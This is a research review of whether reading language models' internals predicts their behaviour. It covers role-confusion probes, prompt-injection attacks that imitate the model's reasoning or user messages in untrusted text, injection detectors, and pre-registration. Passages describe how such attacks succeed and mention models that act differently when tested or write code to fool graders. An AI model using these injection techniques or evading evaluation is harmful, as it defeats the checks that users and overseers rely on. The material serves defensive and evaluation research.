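Userness = P(user | *h*) and CoTness = P(the model's own reasoning | *h*),

where CoT stands for "chain of thought".

The first trials involved no attack. In a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the model's own reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% and the user's messages 3%. The reasoning still scored 83% after the researchers removed every tag, and 85% after they tagged the whole conversation as coming from the user. Across 200 conversations tested on four models, user-written text kept a Userness of 76% to 88% when the researchers relabelled it as tool output. The probe was therefore responding strongly to style, although it was trained only on the effect of tags. This is good evidence for the proposed confusion,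 but it doesn't yet connect the confusion to any failure.

Each attack in the study inserts text imitating a trusted source into a part of the input that deserves less trust. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests in their plain form. With the imitation added, three models in the GPT-5 family complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. Ye and colleagues then had another model reword the added text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is strong evidence that style matters, and the researchers could obtain it without access to activations.

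The researchers then used the probe to measure the CoTness of the added text in both versions of all 313 attacks, 626 attempts in total, before the model generated anything. They grouped the attempts by this reading. The success rate rose almost without interruption from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest.

Some of that rise comes from mixing the two versions. A measure that could only tell the imitations from the reworded texts would still put attempts with a 10% success rate at one end and attempts with a 61% rate at the other. The probe would then have added only the difference between 61% and 90%. It may have added even less, because Ye and colleagues give the success rate of the original imitations on gpt-oss-20b as 61% in one place and above 80% in another. If the higher figure is right, knowing which version an attempt used would account for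 nearly all of the rise. A breakdown within the original imitations would show how much the probe adds.

Another of their experiments adds a little evidence. They made partial rewordings that each removed one aspect of the style, giving six versions in all. The versions rank in the same order by average CoTness as by success, except for a tie. For example, rewording only the sentence structure lowered CoTness from 79% to 42% and success from 61% to 26%. So, at least on average, CoTness tracks how closely the style is imitated, not just whether it is.

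In the second large experiment, an agent (a model that can operate tools) had to summarize a web page containing a planted command. The researchers wrote 212 framings for the same command. Some claimed that the command came from the user, some gave another source, and 30 were controls that gave no source. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts, sampling from the framings and from ten web pages. They measured Userness only on the words of the command, not on those of the framing. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where Userness was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

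Here the researchers did check an obvious rival explanation, that framings claiming to come from the user might work better and the probe might only be picking out those framings. They fitted a logistic regression with both Userness and the claimed source, allowing for repeated use of the same framing, and Userness still predicted success. Their coefficient of 6.01 means that, among framings that claim the same source, an extra ten percentage points of Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. A stricter test would compare the probe with a person or a text classifier rating how much each framing looks like a genuine message from a user. If those ratings predicted success equally well, the activations would have added nothing to the prediction.

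This experiment tests whether an internal reading can rank existing attacks. It differs from the earlier searches because Ye and colleagues did not use the probe to choose which attempts to make, and the success rates include the attempts that failed. Such a ranking could help a developer stop an agent before it acts. But the method needs the attack as input, so it can't warn of attacks that nobody has written yet. The evidence is also narrow, because all 1,000 attempts used one model, one command and one task.

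Ye and colleagues report a smaller test outside prompt injection, with explicit baselines. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system instructions and the user's message conflicted, and tried to predict when the model would follow the user. The ratio of the probe's readings for the two roles had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the activations, and 0.52 for a version with shuffled labels. The first two baselines are weak, but they show that the probe wasn't only measuring length or overall activity.

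### Whether the attack or the mechanism came first

Ye and colleagues developed the attack before the paper. They mention that they created it in late 2025 for a red-teaming contest that OpenAI held on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. However, in their longer write-up for the web, they describe the probes first and then introduce the attack as a way to test what the probes had revealed, so a reader could easily conclude that they discovered the attack by looking inside the model.

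The mechanism, or an early form of it, is also older. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the contest entry by Ye and Cui, which Durner, who wrote the article, heard presented at the closing symposium. Ye and Cui had trained a classifier on the model's chat roles, and it grouped the added text with the model's own reasoning. Durner calls this a "check" on the activations, which would fit the attack having come before the explanation. But that is only his word choice, and neither he nor Ye and colleagues state which idea came first during the contest.

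So the record doesn't support crediting the probes with finding the attack. The entry's success in the contest adds little support. According to Durner, the contest drew more than 600 submissions, and a contest of that size is itself a search. Some entries will break the model whatever theories their authors hold, and the judges will notice those.

The agent experiment has a better claim to be a test of the theory. An explanation of why imitated reasoning works also implies that imitated user messages should work, and that a different measurement, Userness, should distinguish the successes from the failures. If Ye and colleagues had this explanation before they ran the experiment, the result is use-novel. They present the result as an implication of their theory, but they predict only its direction, with no expected success rate and no dated record of the prediction.

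Ye and colleagues write that the leading closed models can now mostly resist the attack that imitates reasoning. They think this is because the models have learned not to rely on text that looks like reasoning, and not because they have become better at identifying where text came from. If they are right, a newer model could have the same high CoTness reading and almost never comply. The rise from 9% to 90% would then be specific to gpt-oss-20b and its developer's defences at the time, and an analyst couldn't use it to forecast another model's failure rate.

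### Role probes on other models

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey published an independent test, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which compared five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internals. They tested one Qwen model and one Gemma model, each on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. They sorted the attacks by whether the model had followed the planted instruction. They fixed every detector's scores before attaching these outcomes, so nobody could tune a detector to the results.

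The table shows how well the role probes and two of the other methods told attacks from harmless inputs, as AUROCs.

| Method | Qwen: attacks that succeeded | Qwen: attacks that failed | Gemma: attacks that succeeded | Gemma: attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probes | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention shifts from the user's task to the untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
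| PIShield, a probe trained to recognize inputs that contain an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, the role probes gave relatively higher scores to the attacks that succeeded, as the theory of role confusion predicts. PIShield gave relatively higher scores to the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may recognize and reject blatant injections, so an injection detector responds most strongly to the harmless ones. For successful attacks, the role probes ranked third of the five methods on Qwen and fourth on Gemma.

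Gupta and Tembey label all of these role-probe figures exploratory. They measured how much the untrusted text resembled system instructions, whereas Ye and colleagues measured how much it resembled user messages. They also put the untrusted text in the user's message rather than in tool output. They name the original kind of measurement, Userness in real tool output, as the confirmatory one, but report no result for it. The study therefore gives mild support to a related claim but does not test the original one.

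The choice of attacks weakens even the exploratory result. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, keeping only the versions that worked. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma and 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The strengthened versions added text presenting the planted instruction as authoritative. That text could by itself make the probe rate the passage as more like a system instruction, so it may account for some of the difference between successes and failures. On Gemma, where strengthened attacks were most common, the difference was only 0.046.

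Comparing successful attacks directly with failed ones would also be more informative, since a developer who knows that an input contains an injection still wants to know whether it will work. Gupta and Tembey cite a study in which a detector identified injections with an AUROC of 1.000 but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on successes reached 0.953. Role probes need to be scored on the same comparison.

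### Controls for a guided search

A search guided by a mechanism can become evidence for that mechanism if the searcher adds some comparisons. The most obvious is a second search of equal size that doesn't use the mechanism. Suppose an analyst tries the 100 wordings with the weakest refusal signal, and 12 produce a failure. A colleague tries 100 wordings drawn at random from the same pool, and 9 produce a failure. The gap is three percentage points, with a standard error of about four, so measuring the signal may not have helped. If only 2 of the colleague's wordings had produced a failure, the gap would be ten points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison also has to count the computing time used to measure the signal. If the analyst ran the model on 1,000 wordings to find her 100, the colleague should get the same amount of computing time for further tries.

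Even if the selected wordings succeed more often than a random draw, the refusal direction may not be the reason, because ranking the wordings on almost any internal quantity might have worked as well. The analyst can test this by drawing random directions of the same length, selecting the 100 wordings with the lowest reading on each, and comparing the success rates. The same control applies if she edits activations, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. But most random directions track nothing in particular, so they are easy to outperform. A stricter control is a direction that tracks a simple property of the request, such as its length or formality. If selecting on that direction finds as many failures, the analyst has probably just rediscovered that the model refuses long or formal requests less often.

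She also has to count every attempt, including those from earlier versions of the method. Someone who tries five layers, four ways of averaging and three sets of prompts has run 60 searches, and the best of 60 will look good even if none is useful. Ye and colleagues did well on this in their agent experiment, where they included all 1,000 attempts in the result. They did not compare their probes with random directions in either of the large experiments.

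Finally, the researcher can predict the success rate before she starts, for example that at least 10% of these 100 wordings will work and no more than 3% of a random 100. She should take the rate for the random wordings from the base rate for similar models and requests, and test wordings that she didn't use to develop the method.

This approach could be tried on line breaking, where failures are harmless and the test would need only a few thousand lines of text. A researcher could take a model with a curve like the one Gurnee and colleagues found, list 200 short character sequences, and rank them by how much attention they draw from the heads that do the counting. Before running the test, she could write down a prediction that at least half of the top 20 will disturb the line breaks, and fewer than one in twenty of the rest. For comparison, she could rank the same sequences by the attention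 they draw from randomly chosen heads. The results could clearly show that the mechanism doesn't predict these failures.

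## Tests on inputs and models kept out of the analysis

The proposed line-breaking experiment would be a held-out test, which uses inputs or models that the researcher kept out of the analysis behind her prediction. Such a test removes one weakness of a guided search, because she has to count every held-out case, not only those that worked. Since 2025, several groups have tested predictions from models' internals this way. In some tests the internals predicted unseen behaviour well, while in others they added nothing. Much of the difference comes from which rival forecasts each group used for comparison.

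### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. They used transformers, the type of network behind language models. For a string of *n* brackets, let *o*(*j*) be the number of opening brackets among the first *j*, and *c*(*j*) the number of closing ones. A network could learn either of these rules:

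counting: accept if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: accept if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*.

Both rules accept `(())()` and reject `(()(`, but they give different results for `())(()`. The counting rule accepts it because it has three opening and three closing brackets. The nesting rule rejects it because its first three brackets are one opening and two closing.

The rules agree on all the training strings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, whichever rule it had learned. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. About a quarter of the networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule implies, while others rejected most of them. Eighteen networks judged these strings by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they didn't use on strings like those in training. Similarly, a developer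 whose model refuses every harmful request in its safety training data can't tell from those refusals which rule the model learned, since many rules would produce them.

To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention heads at the end of the string, where the network produces its answer. In some networks, a head's attention clearly separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did this for at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. A network that tracks these positions seems likely to follow the nesting rule.

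Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head.

Li and colleagues also ran two held-out tests. In one, they fitted each forecasting method on 150 randomly chosen networks and scored it on the other 120. In the other, they left out all 30 networks that had the same number of layers and the same weight decay (a training setting that keeps the network's weights small). The table gives the AUROC for predicting which held-out networks would follow the nesting rule.

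| Basis of the forecast | Randomly chosen networks | Networks from a new training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On randomly chosen networks, someone who knew only the training settings would have made better forecasts than someone who had looked inside. On new settings, looking inside would have given better forecasts, but this result is less impressive because the baseline, which used only the training settings, was bound to do little better than chance. The 30 networks in each held-out group had the same number of layers and the same weight decay, so only their number of heads could help the baseline distinguish them, and that had no significant effect on the rule.

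The 0.73 still shows that the heads can partly distinguish networks with the same depth and weight decay, which differ mainly in their random seeds. Chang and colleagues failed to predict this kind of difference for jailbreaks from measurements on base models. Li and colleagues found a weaker version of their result in 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. A network given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" could move the first auxiliary verb to the front or, correctly, the main one. Attention to the main verb on familiar sentences predicted which one a network moved with an AUROC of 0.76.

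### Predictive heads that work against the rule

If hierarchical heads produced the nesting rule, disabling them should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with a head that picked out violations (positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones) became worse at applying the rule. Other networks, which had sign-matching heads that attend to violations only when the last position in the string is itself a violation, became better at applying it. Their heads had been suppressing the rule, even though networks with sign-matching heads were more likely to follow it.

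This result depends on classifying the heads by what they did on the unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings picked out violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers grouped networks by their heads' behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the forecast, disabling attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. So the heads that suppress the rule only partly overlap with the heads used for the forecast. In the English task, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

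A good marker of a rule therefore need not help produce it. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair with tolerance to painkillers without claiming that one causes the other. In their view, an interpretation that predicts behaviour is worth having even if it misdescribes the mechanism. If they are right, interpretability can be credited with a successful forecast even when the forecast doesn't confirm the forecaster's account of the mechanism.

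The experiment also shows that ablating a mechanism on familiar inputs may not show how much it matters on unfamiliar ones. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the model's outputs on unfamiliar strings substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An analyst who ablates a refusal mechanism in English therefore can't assume that it will matter equally in another language.

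### Detecting wrong answers to altered questions

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that the features a model actually uses are the most reliable predictors. Li and colleagues had compared many networks, but Huang and colleagues tried to predict which answers from a single model, Llama 3 8B, would be correct.

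One of Huang and colleagues' five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The model has to compare the price with each bound, which produces an intermediate result. They located the activations that carry such results by copying activations from one question to another and checking that the answer changed as the algorithm implied. They then used these activations in two ways.

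The more successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate result properly on a new question. The researchers copy the relevant activations from that question into the model's runs on *k* familiar questions that it answered correctly. If the new question's intermediate result is sound, it should steer those runs to the answer that it implies. The score is the share of runs in which this happens:

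score = (1/*k*) × (number of runs that give the implied answer).

A low score suggests the model isn't solving the new question in its usual way, so its answer may be wrong.

*Value probing* is cheaper. The researchers train a classifier on familiar questions to read the value of the intermediate result from the activations. For a new question *x*, the score is the probability that the classifier gives to the likeliest value:

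score = max over *v* of P(*v* | activations on *x*).

If the activations fall between the regions for different values, or far outside them, the classifier's confidence should be lower, and the researchers predict an error. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

For the held-out tests, Huang and colleagues changed details of the input that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency, the language or the spelling. They used AUROC to score how well each method separated correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows five of the ten changes. The confidence column gives the best score from four methods that use the probabilities the model assigned to its own output.

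| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Working out which of two people a sentence refers to, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
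| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes, while value probing often did worse than the ordinary methods. Tests on familiar questions would have predicted these results poorly. On familiar price questions, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed.

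Counterfactual simulation differs from a probe in more than the features it uses, so its success doesn't isolate the value of causal features. Huang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of probe at different places in the model. Over the ten changes, probes averaged 0.78 on causally relevant activations, 0.71 on the last token and 0.68 on causally irrelevant activations. However, the causally irrelevant activations did better than the relevant ones for three of the changes, in some cases only slightly.

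These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A feature that plays no part in producing a model's answer may stop tracking that answer when the input changes, but such a by-product can still help identify which of many models learned a particular rule.

Counterfactual simulation detects errors only after the model has made them, because it requires the model's answer to the new question and then several more runs. It could still help a user who doesn't know the right answer. The method also requires a known algorithm for the task. Its lead was small on multiple-choice questions about mixed subjects, where researchers know little about how the model finds the answer.

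### Against a reader of the transcript

Huang and colleagues compared their methods with confidence scores and probes, but not with a capable reader. On the price questions, anyone could find every error by checking the numbers in the question and answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability tools with such a reader, a strong language model that reads the conversation but has no access to the activations.

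The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picks out surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30.

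Karvonen and colleagues turned these edits into claims, each stating that an edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were about edits the agent had thought worth testing, so they weren't easy to dismiss. After removing claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or confounded by several changes at once, the researchers had 1,294 left for Gemma.

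A second agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else to go on. In the others it could make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. The third tool was a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with agents from OpenAI and Google. These are the AUROCs:

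| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini's forecasts much worse. The researchers got the same result when they replaced Gemma with a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, and when they restored the claims they had removed. Varying the number of tool calls or the amount of text each call covered made no difference either.

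The tools did affect the agents' predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude more often concluded that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch and filled in the name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

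The main difficulty seems to be that descriptions of activations rarely connect a cause to an effect. The autoencoder's output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript. But the researchers found a statement that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims they examined. Vaguer clues were more common, but adding them to the transcript reader's forecast raised its AUROC by 0.001.

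Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them. They reasoned that a tool which changed the activations and let the model respond would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. This rule excludes counterfactual simulation, so their result isn't evidence against that method. The task was also harder than in the studies by Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, who knew the candidate rules or algorithms beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues' agent had to use general-purpose tools to judge a different possible cause in every conversation.

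In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues explain why the result may not extend to harder cases. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly inside the model. Researchers often use the tools in practice, including in developers' safety reports, to find out what a model treated as true rather than to predict the effect of an edit. They can also concentrate on the few unusually specific readings, while the experiment averaged over all of them. Karvonen and colleagues still consider a failure on simple, checkable causes discouraging for cases that nobody can check.

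Defenders of such tools sometimes say their real value is in suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, an analyst who claims a tool led her to a hypothesis should check whether a model could have guessed it from a description of the behaviour.

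A newer study suggests that a model's internals can contain information that its transcripts lack. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6 27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role that shares the ordinary assistant's weights and activations. On held-out tests of whether the assistant had lied, cheated or flattered the user, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907. A stronger model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the data alone can't explain its success. However, when the observer and the transcript reader could both reason before answering, they did about equally well. Karvonen and colleagues had also trained models to predict their own behaviour and found no advantage over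 other models trained on the same data. Even an accurate observer provides only a model's answers, without explaining the mechanism behind the behaviour.

### Forecasting the effects of training

A developer might also want to know what a set of training data will do to a model before using it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The idea behind using them as forecasts is that data whose activations point strongly along a trait's vector will strengthen that trait. If *v* is the vector and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the model's activations on *n* training examples, a simple reading for the data is

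(1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ·*v*.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to models fine-tuned on false statements in four domains. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism shifted most, and they shifted further when the data were more wrong. The researchers then used the original model to measure the traits in the training data. In every domain, the same three traits rose as the data became more wrong, so measurements that required no fine-tuning identified the traits that fine-tuning shifted most.

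But a fact-checker could also tell which data were more wrong, without using activations. The vectors should be credited with prediction only if they can identify which of several equally false datasets will do more damage. *Knowingly Wrong* makes the same distinction, concluding that the readings reflect how false the data are and treating their relation to misalignment as a separate question.

*Concept Influence* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers score every training example for its expected effect on a trait, then retrain the model without some of the examples. If a scoring method is good, removing the highest-scoring examples should produce the model with the weakest trait, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should produce the model with the strongest. Both results come from new training runs, and either could contradict the method's predictions. The methods compared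 in the study include a measure from Chen and colleagues' work.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* makes a forecast without using personas. It measures how close a test question lies to the average training example in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer the question, the worse the model's answers after fine-tuning on harmful data. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance ordered the questions perfectly. The paper also argues that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. If so, persona vectors might still forecast emergent misalignment, but as markers rather than causes, like the sign-matching heads.

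Comparing either method with two rival forecasts would show how much it adds. The first could use ordinary text-comparison software to measure how similar the question is to the training data, without using the model's activations. The second would use random directions in place of the named traits to test whether those traits matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) makes the second kind of forecast, using a question's squared readings on 150 random directions to predict how well aligned the model's answer will be after fine-tuning.

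Forecasters also need to define what counts as a shift, because even harmless fine-tuning changes a model a little. *Alignment Forecasting* measures each model's misbehaviour on 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training. It counts a change only if the change is consistent across the questions and larger than those that harmless training data produces in the same model. Without such a threshold, a forecaster who predicted slightly worse behaviour could get credit for a side effect of training in general.

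### The case for just running the model

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a November 2022 essay, argues that looking inside a model is usually the wrong way to predict what it will do. Astronomers can calculate the earth's position millions of years from now, but an ecosystem often depends on so many interactions that the only way to learn its future is to let it unfold. The essay calls such systems computationally irreducible and says advanced AI systems could plausibly be among them. If they are, the most efficient way to predict an AI's behaviour in an environment is to run it there.

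The objection is clearly right about most of the experiments above. Li and colleagues could identify a network's rule by giving it a few unbalanced strings. Karvonen and colleagues got their labels by running the edited prompts, and they acknowledge that doing well on their test is not useful in itself. The objection also applies to an analyst who forecasts whether a model will comply with requests in a new language, if she can translate the requests and try them.

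A commenter on the essay replies that useful predictions can be much coarser than the behaviour itself. The commenter agrees that nobody can foresee an advanced system's exact actions. But someone who looked inside a chess program and found that it searches ahead and rates winning positions highly could guess that it plays well, without predicting a single move. Someone might likewise find that a model checks whether it is still in training, and that the result influences much else that it does. The commenter admits that expecting such a clear finding is unrealistically optimistic. The essay also accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions, but says these are likely to be limited in scope, and recommends simple models, such as those of game theory, over detailed study of internals.

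Running a model shows whether it will fail only if someone can reproduce the situation that matters. A model that recognizes tests may behave well in them and differently in use. Developers can't safely try out an action whose consequences would be catastrophic. Other failures are too rare to show up in testing. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a developer needs to run about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, although millions of users might produce that many in a day. Developers also can't observe how a dataset changes a model's behavior until they have paid to train the model on it.

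*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies simple networks with many neurons in each layer and random weights. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The paper instead calculates how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, and gets a more accurate estimate for the same amount of computation. It conjectures that such an analysis can match any other method of estimation, provided the analyst knows how training or selection produced the weights. The paper calls this conjecture bold, since it would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Language models don't have random weights, so the result shows only that running a network isn't always the most efficient way to learn about it.

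These replies make interpretability most valuable where its forecasts are hardest to check. Karvonen and colleagues respond by testing the tools on questions of the same form with known answers, and they think their negative result matters for that reason. This is reasonable only if the checkable cases resemble the hard-to-check ones. A tool that fails on coding errors might still detect deception, but anyone relying on it for that needs evidence from another test.

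### How a held-out test differs from a prospective one

A held-out test guarantees less than a prospective prediction because the researcher often already has the outcomes and may have looked at them.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) explains why researchers set aside test data. They usually fit a model on one set of data, check it on a second, and go back to improve it. After enough rounds, the model overfits the second set too, so they need a third set that they haven't used. The third set no longer guards against overfitting if they revise the method after seeing it. Competition organizers avoid this problem by keeping the outcomes secret from entrants. For other research, the paper proposes registering plans twice, before training and again before testing.

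Held-out networks can still influence the analysis, as they did in the bracket experiment. Li and colleagues fitted their forecasts on some networks and scored them on others, but they had also studied the behaviour of all 270 and used it to define the group they were trying to predict. They have published their code, and training the networks took only about 25 hours on one high-end chip, so another team could train new ones, record a forecast for each from its attention on familiar strings, and only then test that network on unfamiliar strings.

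Researchers can make a held-out test stricter without waiting for new outcomes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method for predicting which other behaviours will change when someone pushes a model's activations in some direction. The method learns only from ordinary runs. One component estimates how a change in an early layer will carry through to a later one, and another reads each behaviour from the later layer. The researchers choose the method's only adjustable setting without using any measured side effects of the behaviour they are about to forecast. Readers still have to trust that they didn't try other designs first.

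The choice of which cases to hold out also affects the score. When Li and colleagues held out networks at random, the training set still contained closely related networks, and the hierarchical heads scored 0.85. When they held out a whole training setting, the score was 0.73. The next safety failure may come from a model, language or tool unlike any in an existing dataset, so a random split will often make a method look better than it would be in use.

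Knowing the outcomes weakens positive results more than negative ones, because researchers who can see the outcomes are most likely to err in favour of the method they are trying to improve. Karvonen and colleagues revised their instructions for using the tools several times and left another AI model running overnight to search for better instructions. If the tools had then done slightly better than the transcript alone, a reader could reasonably have attributed the gain to the search. They did no better, and this negative result is more convincing because the researchers had these chances to improve the tools' performance.

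## Predictions registered before the result was seen

Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, a researcher with a positive result has to show that she didn't keep adjusting her method until it worked. Pre-registration can help her show this, because it means publishing a dated record of her predictions, measures and scoring rules before she sees the outcome.

### What a registration has to fix

The record should state what will happen, how the researcher will measure it, what number counts as success, and how she will analyse the data. It also needs a date that other people can trust.

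A dated prediction prevents researchers from presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the result as one they held beforehand. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose an analyst expects a model to comply with more harmful requests once it can use software tools. It complies with fewer, so she thinks of a reason and writes her paper as though she had expected this result. Her reason may be correct, but readers will wrongly believe it has survived a test.

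Fixing the measure and the analysis removes choices that a researcher could otherwise make after seeing the data. She might count a half-finished answer as compliance or as refusal, use one automatic judge or another, and keep or drop requests that translate badly. If she has ten defensible analyses, and each has an independent 5% chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

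A numerical threshold stops a researcher from retreating to a weaker claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that a claim which misses a bar fixed in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". By contrast, *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses a margin of five percentage points that was chosen after the estimate was seen. The paper openly labels the margin as a convention rather than a registered threshold.

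A complete list of predictions guards against selective reporting. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or, if the measurement failed a validity check, unscoreable. It also registered results that would count decisively against its claims, and two of the seven that applied occurred. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), on why language models get the signs of numbers wrong, registered six predictions for each model, each with a numerical pass mark, and reports the misses. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) wrote descriptions of three possible outcomes of one experiment in advance, so the researchers couldn't choose a flattering one afterwards. Its list also includes a registered analysis that they never ran.

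These records differ in how well they establish a date. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) saved its predictions in local files with a time stamp and a hash, and says that this isn't a third-party registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. It can show that the text is the same, but not that it existed on the stated day or that the researchers didn't write other versions. Several of the other studies rely on git, a system for tracking changes to files, where authors can set the dates themselves unless an outside service also records them.

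*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on models of fluid flow, describes a stronger arrangement. The researchers' software opened some of the test sets only if the registration was on record and unmodified, and they opened each set only once. They amended the registration once, seven minutes after first filing it and before any evaluation. Readers also need access to the record. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) releases most of its frozen files but withholds ten for now, so outsiders cannot check those.

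### An entry for a safety failure

Apart from the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, these registrations mostly concern questions other than safety failures. An entry for a safety failure might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | One named version of a chat model, and 400 harmful requests translated into languages A and B, which have about the same amount of text online |
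| Prediction | The compliance rate will be at least 15 percentage points higher in A than in B |
| Basis | Readings on the refusal direction, from a stated layer, text position and set of English prompts. The model has not yet answered any of the translated requests |
| Probability | 0.8 |
| Baseline forecast | 0.3, from a colleague who has the previous version's refusal rates and those in neighbouring languages, but no activations |
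| Measure | The share of requests that the model answers in substance, according to two raters who haven't seen the forecast. A third rater settles disagreements |
| Scoring rule | Brier score and skill relative to the colleague, over all 30 language pairs in the registration |
| Miss | Any gap below 15 points, including a higher rate in B |
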